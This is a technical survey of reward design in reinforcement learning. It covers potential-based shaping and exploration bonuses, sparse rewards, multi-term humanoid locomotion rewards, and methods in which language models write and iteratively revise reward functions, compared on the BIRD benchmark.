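In the corridor, the current policy might be to walk to G. Staying in A for one step lowers the task return from 8.1 to 7.29, but the bonus of 1 raises the total to 8.29. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.81, so leaving immediately is better again. The agent may keep a bonus as long as it doesn't give the wrong action a higher total return than the right one. The proof relies on accurate value estimates and on an assumption about which policies training can converge to, so the guarantee is only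 approximate with neural networks.

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier corrections. The best was ADOPES, which introduces the correction gradually as the value estimates improve. It was also the only version reported as significantly better than uncorrected RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). That result comes from a single game and would not pass a strict adjustment for testing three versions.

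### What changes when actions are continuous

Random exploration finds a goal slowly in discrete control, and usually fails to find it in continuous control with many joints. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss in the corridor takes 12 steps on average to reach G from A, and would take about 10,000 if the goal were 100 steps away. A seven-joint arm that must bring every joint into a target interval covering a tenth of its range has a harder problem, because only one in ten million arm positions meets this condition. Small random torques also tend to cancel out, so the arm may hardly leave its starting position. Shaping can therefore help more here, unless the task accepts many different positions.

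Visit counts also become uninformative in continuous control. A grid agent can count four tries of "left" in B, but an arm never returns to exactly the same angles. The bound of Gupta and colleagues depends on a finite number of states, so it doesn't apply without changes. Continuous agents need a measure of similarity, such as the prediction error in RND, which brings back the noisy-TV problem.

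An advantage of continuous states is that nearby states usually have similar values. A neural network can therefore learn something about many similar movements from one successful movement, while a table is updated one entry at a time. Distance to the goal is also easy to measure and often makes a reasonable potential, but it can mislead the agent when there is an obstacle or when contact with an object changes the situation abruptly.

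How continuous the best actions are depends partly on the reward. If an agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible, the best control is often full acceleration followed by full braking. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. A penalty on large actions can change it. Let the torque u lie between −1 and 1, and let its effect on the return be

gu − cu²,

where g is the benefit per unit of torque and c is the weight of the action penalty. The best torque is g/(2c) if that lies within the limits, and otherwise an extreme. With g = 1, a small penalty of c = 0.1 still leads to full torque, while c = 1 leads to half torque.

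In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that policies restricted to extreme actions matched continuous ones on standard benchmarks. Good scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can control a robot finely. The result also narrows the difference between discrete and continuous control. With only two extremes per joint, a seven-joint arm has 128 combinations of actions, compared with ten million at ten levels per joint. Extreme actions also explore more widely. The effects of random torques of −1 or 1 spread about 1.7 times as far as those of torques drawn uniformly from the whole range. On a real robot, however, constant switching between extremes can cause vibration and wear, so designers often need the penalty even if it lowers the benchmark score.

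An action penalty can also stop a sparse reward from working. Until the arm reaches its goal, the agent receives only penalties for moving, so it may learn to keep still. Raising the penalty gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions, can prevent this.

### When a sparse reward is enough

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, which ends the episode. This reward is as uninformative as a sparse one because it stays the same until the end. On reaching tasks with simulated and industrial robot arms, this reward was easier to specify than a guiding reward and led to better final behaviour.

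A guiding reward can produce worse behaviour because it changes the task. Suppose an arm starts 10 centimetres from its target and the reward at each step is minus the remaining distance. Moving 1 centimetre per step takes 10 steps and returns −55. Another policy gets within 1 centimetre in three steps, then moves a millimetre at a time. It takes 13 steps but returns −26.5, so the guiding reward favours the slower policy. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −10 and −13, so the faster policy scores higher. Potential-based shaping would preserve that order, so the example is only an argument against replacing the task reward.

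The result holds only if the untrained policy reaches the goal often enough. Four real robots met this condition and learned to reach targets from camera images within two to three hours. Three hours allow about 1,000 attempts of ten seconds each. If an untrained robot succeeds once in 50 attempts, it gets about 20 successes to learn from even without improving. If it succeeds once in 10,000, it has a 90% chance of getting none. A designer can measure this success rate before training and, if it is too low, enlarge the target or start the robot closer.

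Hindsight relabelling is another way to learn from a sparse reward. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. The policy takes the goal as an input, so one network learns to reach many goals. After a failed attempt, the program stores the run a second time, with the goal changed to the place the agent reached.

In the corridor, an agent told to reach G might step to B and then run out of time. The original record contains only zero rewards. In the relabelled copy, the goal is B and the same step earns the reward for success. The agent learns how to reach B, then C from B, and can later combine what it has learned to reach G. Relabelling requires that the algorithm can learn from stored experience and that the program can recalculate the reward for any goal.

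Relabelling turns failures into useful examples only if the agent reaches an outcome relevant to the task. If an arm has to push a puck but never touches it, every relabelled goal is for the puck to stay where it started. Chance can also distort the examples. If an action moves the puck left only once in ten attempts, relabelling a lucky run makes the action look reliable.

### How far the results can be compared

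| Environment | Actions | Task reward | Shaping | Gain or loss | Runs per setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | Discrete | Distance walked | Guidance after every action | 11 metres after 1,400 episodes, not 7,000 | 10 | Laud and DeJong |
| Mazes | Discrete | 1 at goal | Value estimates in exploration | Large gain in double corridor, small in single | Not stated | Gupta and colleagues |
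| Grid | Discrete | 1 at goal | Distance to goal | Best policy learned only with matching shift | 5 | Müller and Kudenko |
| Cart Pole | Discrete | 1 per step | Pole angle | Faster with shift of 0 or below, failure above 0 | 10 | Müller and Kudenko |
| Mountain Car | Discrete | −1 per step | Speed | Reliable only with shifts of 0 and 1 | 10 | Müller and Kudenko |
| 40 Atari games | Discrete | Change in score, clipped | Agent's own values | Over 10% better in 21 games, worse in 6 | 5 | Adamczyk and colleagues |
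| Pendulum | Continuous | Penalties for angle, speed and torque | Agent's own values | Better over a wide range of η | 20 | Adamczyk and colleagues |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Discrete | Game score | Corrected curiosity bonus | Earlier corrections did worse than plain RND, ADOPES better | 1 to 20 | Forbes and colleagues |
| Robot reaching | Continuous | −1 per step | Guiding reward instead | Worse final behaviour with guidance | Not stated | *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* |

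The walker and grid experiments are the cleanest comparisons because each keeps the guidance fixed and changes only its timing or a constant. The Atari comparison gives the shaped agent more chances to find a good setting. In the robot experiments, the two rewards favour different behaviour, so the result depends on what the designer wants the arm to do.

None of these studies trained agents on the same task with both kinds of action, so we can't tell from them whether shaping helps more in discrete or in continuous control. The only continuous task they used to test a potential was Pendulum, which is small, has one joint, and already has a dense reward.

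Few of the experiments have enough runs to detect moderate gains. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 30 agents with the same algorithm in one simple maze and found large differences between the best and the worst. The agents differed only by chance, in their starting conditions and the experience they gathered. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation across runs to reach the usual 5% significance level, while with 20 runs about 0.6 times is enough. To find out whether a potential is worth keeping, a designer should also train unshaped agents, tune both versions equally and judge them by the task reward alone.

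## How many reward terms a robot needs

A robot trained to walk at a commanded speed usually gets a reward with many terms, because it can reach that speed while hopping, dragging its feet or slamming its joints against their limits. Some humanoid rewards have more than 20 terms, while others have fewer than ten and rely more on varied training conditions.

### The parts of a walking reward

Suppose an operator commands a robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second. About 50 times a second, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the gap between the target and actual angles into a torque, much as a spring and damper would. After each choice, the robot receives a reward, which is a weighted sum of several terms. A velocity-tracking term rewards it for moving at the commanded speed, and an alive bonus rewards it for staying upright. Other terms penalise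 a tilted torso, feet that stay too low while stepping, and the action rate, which is how much the joint targets change from one choice to the next.

A typical tracking term is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in metres per second. It equals 0.96 for an error of 0.1, 0.37 for 0.5 and 0.02 for 1.0. Reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.16 to the reward, but reducing it from 1.0 to 0.9 adds only 0.02, and from 2.0 to 1.9 less than a millionth. A robot standing still with a high target speed therefore gets almost no extra reward for creeping forward.

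Replacing 0.25 with 1 raises the reward for an error of 1.0 to 0.37. But an error of 0.1 then lowers the reward by only 0.01 instead of 0.04, so the robot has less incentive to be precise. A designer can start with a wide curve and narrow it during training. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) tested such schedules for a humanoid's upper body. When the width changed in overly large steps, the reward dropped sharply, the agent concentrated on other terms, and its position and orientation errors grew. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) suggests starting with modest commanded speeds, which keeps the initial errors small.

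The other terms compete with tracking. This invented example shows the reward per step for three behaviours.

| Term | Standing still | Smooth walk at 0.9 m/s | Jerky walk at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Alive bonus | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Torso tilt | 0 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Low feet | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Action rate | 0 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.12 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

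The smooth walk has the highest total. The jerky walk overtakes it if the designer cuts the action-rate weight to less than a quarter of its original value, and standing still becomes best if the designer multiplies the weight by more than about 33.

Even within that range, a penalty can keep the robot motionless early in training, as with the reaching arm. A clumsy first attempt at 0.1 m/s raises the tracking term by only 0.02, while the penalty for its jerky movements might be 0.15. At a tenth of the full weight, the penalty is 0.015, so the attempt earns slightly more reward than staying still. Designers often start with such low weights and raise them during training, a method called a penalty curriculum. Lee warns that abrupt changes can destabilise the agent's value estimates, and recommends judging the policy by the final task throughout training so that it doesn't end up suited to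 an intermediate reward.

### A reward with 21 terms

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with 21 terms to train TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. The paper's table of these terms leaves out the signs of their weights.

| Term | Weight | Fault it discourages |
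|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity | 1.2 each | Ignoring the commanded speed |
| Turning velocity | 2.2 | Ignoring the commanded turn |
| Yaw drift | 0.4 | Turning without a command to turn |
| Torso height | 2.0 | Crouching or bouncing |
| Torso orientation | 1.6 | Leaning or twisting |
| Roll stability | 1.4 | Swaying from side to side |
| Smooth torso motion | 0.6 | Shaking |
| Position and direction of the swinging foot | 0.45 each | Misplaced steps |
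| Position and direction of the standing foot | 0.25 each | Poor support |
| Contact schedule | 0.9 | Stepping out of rhythm |
| Force symmetry | 0.7 | Limping |
| Joint deviation | 0.18 | Odd postures |
| Action rate | 0.001 | Abrupt commands |
| Energy | 0.0004 | Wasted power |
| Joint limits | 0.4 | Driving joints past their limits |
| Contact power | 0.015 | Scuffing the ground |
| Impact force | 0.5 | Landing with more than 1,100 newtons |
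| Landing speed | 2.0 | Bringing a foot down faster than 1.5 m/s |

Most of this reward concerns how the robot moves. A robot that stands upright and still can collect up to 6.5 per step from the terms for height, orientation, roll, smoothness, symmetry and joint deviation. The velocity term adds at most 1.2 for walking forward at the commanded speed. The foot terms also encourage stepping by comparing the robot's feet with a reference path, calculated from the command with a formula. Without that reference, the robot moved jerkily, especially when walking sideways.

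The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. The energy term has the smallest weight, yet a robot using 1,000 watts of mechanical power loses 0.4 reward per step.

Designers often add reward terms after seeing a particular fault. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes several cases from a 19-term reward for the Go1, a four-legged robot. Earlier policies had reached the joint limits for single steps, so the researchers added a penalty with a weight of 100. Penalties for thigh and calf contact stopped the robot from scraping its calves on the ground when it walked backwards. The researchers also penalized foot force to soften landings and protect the hardware. This penalty has a weight of only 0.00002, but it can become large because the weight multiplies the square of the force. A foot pressing with 50 newtons incurs a penalty of 0.05, while one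 landing with 500 newtons incurs a penalty of 5, which equals the maximum reward for tracking linear velocity.

### A reward with fewer than ten terms

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, argue that rewards with 20 or more terms are hard to tune and often make training brittle. They include a term only if it seems necessary. Their walking reward consists of

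- tracking of the commanded linear and turning velocities
- tracking of a target height for the swinging foot
- a penalty for leaving the default pose
- a penalty for feet that cross or do not point the same way
- an alive bonus
- a penalty for a tilted torso
- a penalty on the action rate.

All the penalties grow during training as episodes get longer, so a robot that falls immediately receives lower penalties than one that stays up.

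The researchers trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in thousands of parallel simulations on one RTX 4090 graphics card. They randomised mass, friction, controller gains, action delay and, for the G1, centre of mass, and they used both flat and rough ground. The commanded velocity changed every 10 seconds, and one command in five was zero so that the robots also learned to stand. The simulation pushed each robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version, which meant about ten pushes in a 20-second episode. After 15 minutes of training, the robots tracked their commands well in simulation, and the researchers transferred policies to both real robots.

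Seo and colleagues used two algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, that train repeatedly on stored experience. Both learned much faster than PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of work, which discards experience after using it. PPO also struggled with the frequent pushes. But they used essentially the same reward for all three, so the comparison does not show that a reward with few terms speeds up training.

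The researchers tested many details of the algorithm separately, including the discount factor, the normalisation and the number of parallel simulations. They did not remove reward terms one at a time or train the same robots with more terms. Their results therefore show that fewer than ten terms can be enough under these training conditions, but not that each term is needed or that 20 would do worse. The learning curves report only the reward for tracking linear velocity, so they do not measure energy use or wear on the robot.

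### Varied terrain in place of reward terms

Much of the case for short rewards goes back to *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a quadruped and a humanoid. Every episode had a new obstacle course with hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls or uneven ground. The reward was mainly for forward speed. For the quadruped, it was

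r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²,

where v is the forward speed, n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands.

This reward has no term for jumping, yet the walker learned to jump over gaps and over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others.

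Obstacles can replace a reward term for foot height. Suppose a robot is rewarded for distance and can either shuffle at 2 m/s without lifting its feet or walk at 1.8 m/s with high steps. In 20 seconds on flat ground, it covers 40 metres by shuffling and 36 by walking, so shuffling earns more reward. If a hurdle is placed 10 metres from the start, the robot stops there when it shuffles but still covers 36 metres when it walks, so walking now earns more under the same reward.

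The obstacles also have to be easy enough at first. A robot learns to jump only if it sometimes clears a hurdle by chance, so it would learn very little on a course with only tall hurdles. The walker improved faster when hurdle height increased gradually along the course than when high and low hurdles came in random order.

Heess and colleagues also compared walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles with others trained on flat ground. When they changed the friction, slope, surface and motor strength, the hurdle-trained policies tended to cope better. The advantage was notable only in some cases, and they compared representative policies instead of averages over many runs.

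The humanoid was less reliable. Its gait varied between runs with identical settings, and the results were sensitive to the reward, the rule for ending an episode and the algorithm. Heess and colleagues obtained good policies for every terrain, but also gaits they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They expected richer environments to improve robustness but did not claim variety would be enough.

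Later work supports the idea that one simple reward can serve many bodies. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) used the same small set of rewards for nine types of robot. A real four-legged robot learned from scratch to walk forward at roughly 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes of practice. In simulation, two-legged robots learned to walk with the same reward, but a three-legged one reached only 0.01 m/s. Hafner and colleagues, who include Heess, also write that skills learned as in the earlier work often lack the smoothness and efficiency that real hardware needs.

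*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) took variety further by training one policy on randomly generated robots, with and without wheels. On ten new simulated robots, the policy covered on average 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 99% for policies trained on each robot. It also controlled unfamiliar real robots and coped with a locked knee, which training had not included. However, a policy with a different type of memory covered only 37% after the same training. Variety therefore helps only if the policy can identify which body it has. The reward still included penalties for torque, abrupt actions and movements that could damage the hardware.

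### What the rest of the training supplies

The number of terms is a misleading measure of design effort, because a designer can often move a requirement out of the reward.

| Requirement | In the reward | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric gait | Force symmetry (Cha and colleagues) | Mirrored training data (Seo and colleagues) |
| Only the feet touch the ground | Thigh and calf penalties (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz) | The episode ends (Seo and colleagues) |
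| Joints stay within limits | Joint-limit penalty (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz) | Limited range of joint targets (Hafner and colleagues) |
| Smooth movement | Action-rate penalty (Seo and colleagues) | Filter on the joint targets (Hafner and colleagues) |

With mirrored data, the program also trains on a left-right reflection of the robot's experience. A filter averages the last few joint targets before the controller receives them. Neither counts as a reward term, but the designer still has to choose each one and check that it works.

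Cha and colleagues compared three ways of disturbing a simulated robot on the same walking task. Standard domain randomisation varied quantities such as mass and friction. A second method applied random forces and varied motor strength. Their own method used a small neural network, with new random weights in each episode, to convert the robot's state into extra joint torques. These torques can imitate effects that the simulator leaves out, such as elastic joints.

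In simulation, the researchers widened the range of conditions to 10% beyond training. Policies trained with standard randomisation succeeded in 89.5% of episodes, compared with 98.4% for those trained with neural-network disturbances. On the real robot, with heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft gym mat underfoot, every policy trained with standard randomisation fell, while all those trained with neural-network disturbances kept walking. The comparison used only three training runs per method, but both methods used the same 21 reward terms, so those terms alone did not make the robot robust.

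Widening the randomisation ranges helps only up to a point. When Cha and colleagues compared three ranges, the forward velocity error under normal conditions was 0.35 m/s with narrow randomisation, 0.20 m/s with intermediate and 0.27 m/s with wide. A policy that must handle very different robots tends to move cautiously on all of them. Lee therefore recommends measuring the real robot's important properties first and randomising only the uncertainty that remains.

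Dowdy and Chagas Vaz needed to model the motors as well. They recorded joint movements on the real Go1 and trained a neural network to predict the torques. Before they added this model to the simulator, they had significant trouble transferring policies to the robot.

The rule for ending an episode can determine whether the reward has any effect. In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a humanoid had to get up after a fall and continue a kung fu routine. When a fall ended the episode immediately, every episode that began with a fall lasted one step, so the robot never practised getting up. Allowing it three seconds on the ground extended episodes to about 150 steps, but it still did not stand up. Only the full design, which combined this allowance with added rewards for height and torso orientation, reached the maximum of 500 steps.

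### What extra terms can add

Terrain and pushes in training can replace a reward term only if the fault that term penalizes makes the robot slower or more likely to fall in simulation. Worn gears, hot motors and loud footsteps usually do neither. A designer who wants to prevent them has to penalize them in the reward, design the controller to avoid them or set constraints on them. A designer who prefers one of two equally fast and stable gaits has to specify that preference in one of the same ways.

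Several recent studies removed reward terms and measured the effect. In *H^2MARL* (2026), removing the foot-slip term from a humanoid's reward doubled its velocity error and increased the energy it used per distance traveled to about seven times the original level. Removing the alternating-step term instead increased the error by 66% and the energy use sixfold. Performance was worst with both terms removed.

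*SKATER* (2026) trained a humanoid to roller-skate and repeated each test with five random seeds. One term rewarded the robot for keeping its zero-moment point, which indicates whether it is tipping, within the area of support. Without this term, survival under the most difficult command fell from 65% to 26%. Removing the symmetry term raised survival under normal conditions to its highest level, so a designer who counted only falls would have deleted it. But without it, the robot shuffled with its feet close to the ground, used more energy and followed turning commands less accurately.

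Similarly, when *RuN* (2025) removed the task reward from a humanoid's training, the robot imitated human movement better but failed the walking task.

Other terms are unnecessary. In *Acrobotics* (2025), removing the penalties for torque variation and joint acceleration did not appreciably change a four-legged robot's performance on an obstacle course. The paper suggests that their weights were too small to matter. The torque penalty's weight was one millionth of the action-rate penalty's. But as the foot-force example shows, a designer has to multiply a term's weight by the values the term takes during walking to tell whether it is negligible.

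These tests probably overstate how many terms a robot needs. The designers usually tuned the weights with every term present and did not retune them after removing one, so a poor result may mean that the remaining weights no longer balance. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), which trained a robot hand to walk on its fingers, did not retune its weights either. Even so, removing one term for the direction of movement made the hand use its five fingers more evenly. The researchers kept that term only because they had already trained the hardware policies with it.

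### Adding and removing terms

A designer can treat each new reward term as a hypothesis about a fault and use a measurement to confirm it. The following procedure combines Lee's advice with the lessons from these experiments.

1. **Choose the tests before training.** They should include fixed commands, terrains and pushes that training did not use. Useful measurements are the share of runs that end in a fall, the velocity error, the energy per metre, the peak foot force and the time spent at joint limits. The total reward cannot serve as a measurement, because it changes whenever the designer adds a term.
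2. **Start with a short reward.** Velocity tracking, an alive bonus and an action-rate penalty are a reasonable beginning, with episodes that end when the robot falls. The designer should train at least five runs with different random seeds to find out how much the results vary by chance.
3. **Measure the fault.** If the feet seem to land too hard, the designer records the peak force, say 900 newtons, and decides what would be acceptable, say 600.
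4. **Look for a fix outside the reward.** Feet that catch on the ground call for rougher terrain, falls after a shove for more pushes in training, and joints that hit their limits for a smaller range of targets. Hard landings may cost nothing in the simulator, so they probably need a term or a limit on the force.
5. **Set the weight from the size of the fault.** A penalty of w for every 100 newtons above 600 costs 3w on a 900-newton landing. If the robot can soften its landings only by giving up 0.06 of tracking reward per landing, w must exceed 0.02. The designer can then raise the weight gradually during training.
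6. **Keep the term only if it works.** The peak force should fall by more than the variation between seeds, without an unacceptable increase in falls, velocity error or energy use.
7. **Remove terms again at the end.** For each term, the designer trains without it, adjusts the remaining weights if the robot fails, and deletes the term if no measurement gets worse. Terms aimed at the same fault also need removing together, because either one may hide the absence of the other.

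The push test needs many pushes to be informative. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their robot three times, and it stumbled but recovered each time. A robot that falls after 60% of such kicks would still pass that test about once in 16 attempts. With 100 pushes and no falls, a fall rate above 3% becomes unlikely. The strength of the pushes also matters, and the change in the robot's velocity is a convenient measure of it. A push that changes a 100-kilogram robot's velocity by 0.5 m/s is equivalent to a force of 500 newtons for a tenth of a second.

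Fast simulation makes the final step practical. With eight terms, five seeds and 15 minutes per run, removing each term once takes 10 hours on one graphics card, and removing every possible pair takes another 35. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz needed about three hours per run, so removing each of their 19 terms once, with five seeds, would take about 12 days.

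## Having a language model write the reward

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, judge the policy's behaviour and revise the reward, a loop called iterative reward design. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to propose and revise the rewards, which can automate much of this work. Somebody still has to define good behaviour, either with a score, with an instruction or by watching the results.

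### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these methods. It includes a run of one method, Eureka, on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button.

The language model received a description of the task and the simulator's code, but not the simulator's original reward. It wrote eight reward functions in Python, and all eight passed an automated check for coding errors. The researchers then trained one policy on each reward for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

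Eureka kept the reward that had produced the best policy and dropped the other seven. It then gave the model a record of how each term of that reward, such as the terms for reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and the model used this record to write a revised version. Such a record can help locate a fault that would be hard to identify from a success rate of 0% alone. For example, if the reaching term climbs to its maximum while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm has probably learned to hover at the button.

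Training takes the most compute, so some methods try to reject bad rewards beforehand. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a second model reviews the reward code and sends faulty candidates back for repair. CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successful attempts above failed ones. It is hard to predict from such checks how well a policy will learn. BIRD required each reward to score an expert's run higher than a random one, and this rejected none of about 600 candidates.

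### What the first systems claimed

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write one reward at a time from a hand-written outline of the environment. If the code crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those from expert-written rewards.

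Text2Reward also lets a person watch the trained policy and comment in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down but did not specify which way up. A comment about the torso's orientation was enough for the language model to correct the reward. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100% in the best case, but comments helped less when the first reward was poor.

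*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single attempt at writing a reward with a search. It ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. The paper claims that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% appears to include ties. According to the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The normalised scores also need care. For the first set, Ma and colleagues calculated

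(Eureka's score − sparse reward's score) / |human reward's score − sparse reward's score|.

If the sparse reward scores 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, the result is 1.5. If the human reward instead scores 2.5, the result is 12. An average of these ratios can therefore depend heavily on a few tasks where the human reward was barely better than the sparse one.

The comparison was between one human reward per task and the best reward from a long search, which selected rewards by the task's own score. Eureka's rewards were below human level on average in the first round and surpassed it later, so the evidence is stronger for the search than for the model's first attempt. However, the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

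Without the records of individual terms, the average normalised score on the first set fell by 28.6%. On a selection of tasks, starting Eureka's search from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them.

### Keeping a population of rewards

Eureka needs a score that measures success. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a designer who could write a good score for driving could arguably write a good reward just as easily. They also object to Eureka discarding every candidate except the best, since a reward that scores lower overall may contain a useful term.

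REvolve scores rewards by people's preferences. Evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better behaviour. The Elo system, used in chess, turns these choices into ratings. The program keeps rewards in several groups called islands. To make a new reward, the language model either changes one term of an existing reward or combines terms from two. The new reward joins its island if its rating is at least the island's average. For example, if one driving reward produces good speed control and another produces smooth braking, the model can combine the two terms, even if neither reward is the best so far.

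In the driving test, a fresh group of evaluators gave REvolve's policy a rating of 1575, compared with 1499 for Eureka with human feedback, 1397 for the expert-written reward and 1586 for a human driver. Under the Elo formula, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means people would prefer its driving about 61% of the time. Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds because of the resources each search requires. One generation of 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics cards, so seven generations took about 5,600 card-hours. Ten evaluators also judged 20 pairs each per generation, which adds up to 1,400 human judgements for a full search.

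The researchers then used the final driving rewards to train new policies in unfamiliar surroundings. In heavy traffic, REvolve's policy lasted 135 steps on average, compared with 99 for Eureka's and 71 for the expert reward's. The human driver completed all 1,000 steps. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward might not fix.

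### Judging behaviour from video

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with ratings from a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead.

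The Reward Design Agent (RDA) first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, the model looks at each policy's behaviour, rates every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each rating. The reward whose policy has the highest average rating goes on to the next round. The model then revises both the subtasks and the reward.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. The model gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and rewrote it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If those values are 0.6 and 0, the robot gets no reward for moving the package, whereas multiplying by their average would have given it 30% of the full reward.

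On four humanoid tasks, a vision-language model rated RDA's policies at 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's at 0.47. But RDA's policies had a lower success rate, 0.42 against 0.52. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two methods were close on both measures. In a further test on two tasks, adding the analysis of behaviour to a version of Eureka raised its rating from 0.35 to 0.82, so this analysis seems to account for most of RDA's gain.

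Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to guide the search and GPT-4.1 to rate the final videos. RDA therefore optimised for judgements much like those used to evaluate it, while Eureka did not. Human ratings would be a fairer test.

### Six methods on one budget

These papers used different tasks, language models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. BIRD runs the methods in one shared program. It calls a method supervised if it uses the task's score during the search and unsupervised if it never uses that score.

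They compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks: ten with a robot arm (Meta-World), five simple control tasks (MuJoCo), four in which a robot assists a patient (Assistax) and two with a humanoid (HumanoidBench). The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

| Method | What ranked the candidates | How it searches | Policies trained per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Success or reference reward | Revises the best reward | 40 |
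| REvolve | Success or reference reward | Evolves several islands | 40 |
| RF-Agent | Success or reference reward | Explores a tree of past rewards | 40 |
| R* | Success or reference reward | Recombines terms and refits their numbers | 40 |
| CARD | Nothing | Revises one reward in a dialogue | 4 |
| RDA | Vision-language model's rating | Revises the best reward | 40 |

The first four methods ranked candidates by success on Meta-World. Elsewhere, they ranked them by the reference reward, which comes with the simulator. REvolve therefore ran without the human preferences that Hazra and colleagues designed it to use.

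REvolve did best on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. CARD, which the researchers ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo, did worse with about a tenth of the training, but the difference was smaller than they expected.

Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test, they had Eureka generate 16 candidate rewards, either in one round or over several. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, which were harder, a single round did worst, so feedback helped where the first attempts had not already solved the task. The revisions did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, and rewards closer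 to it did not predict better policies.

### Four choices that helped

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the BIRD researchers tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, adding each to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under the candidate's own reward, instead of the version at the end of training
- summarising the feedback for the language model
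- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its history.

The other 26 choices had small or inconclusive effects. They include giving the model tips on reward engineering, asking the vision-language model for repeated judgements, and keeping 16 surviving rewards. Splitting the search into two islands did not clearly help either, so REvolve's lead remains unexplained. With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, about one would appear to help by chance even if none had any effect.

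The researchers then developed their own method, ERA-U, by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. ERA-U adds five things to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code. Training keeps the policy version with the highest return under the candidate's reward. The vision-language model gives a continuous score twice, and it sees the simulator's state as well as the images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward.

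Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order held when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used during development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain, because the text of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* excludes REvolve from the supervised methods that ERA-U beats. The ranking counts how often one method's run outscores another's, so it doesn't measure the size of the differences. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can be effective, and expect further search to find better ones.

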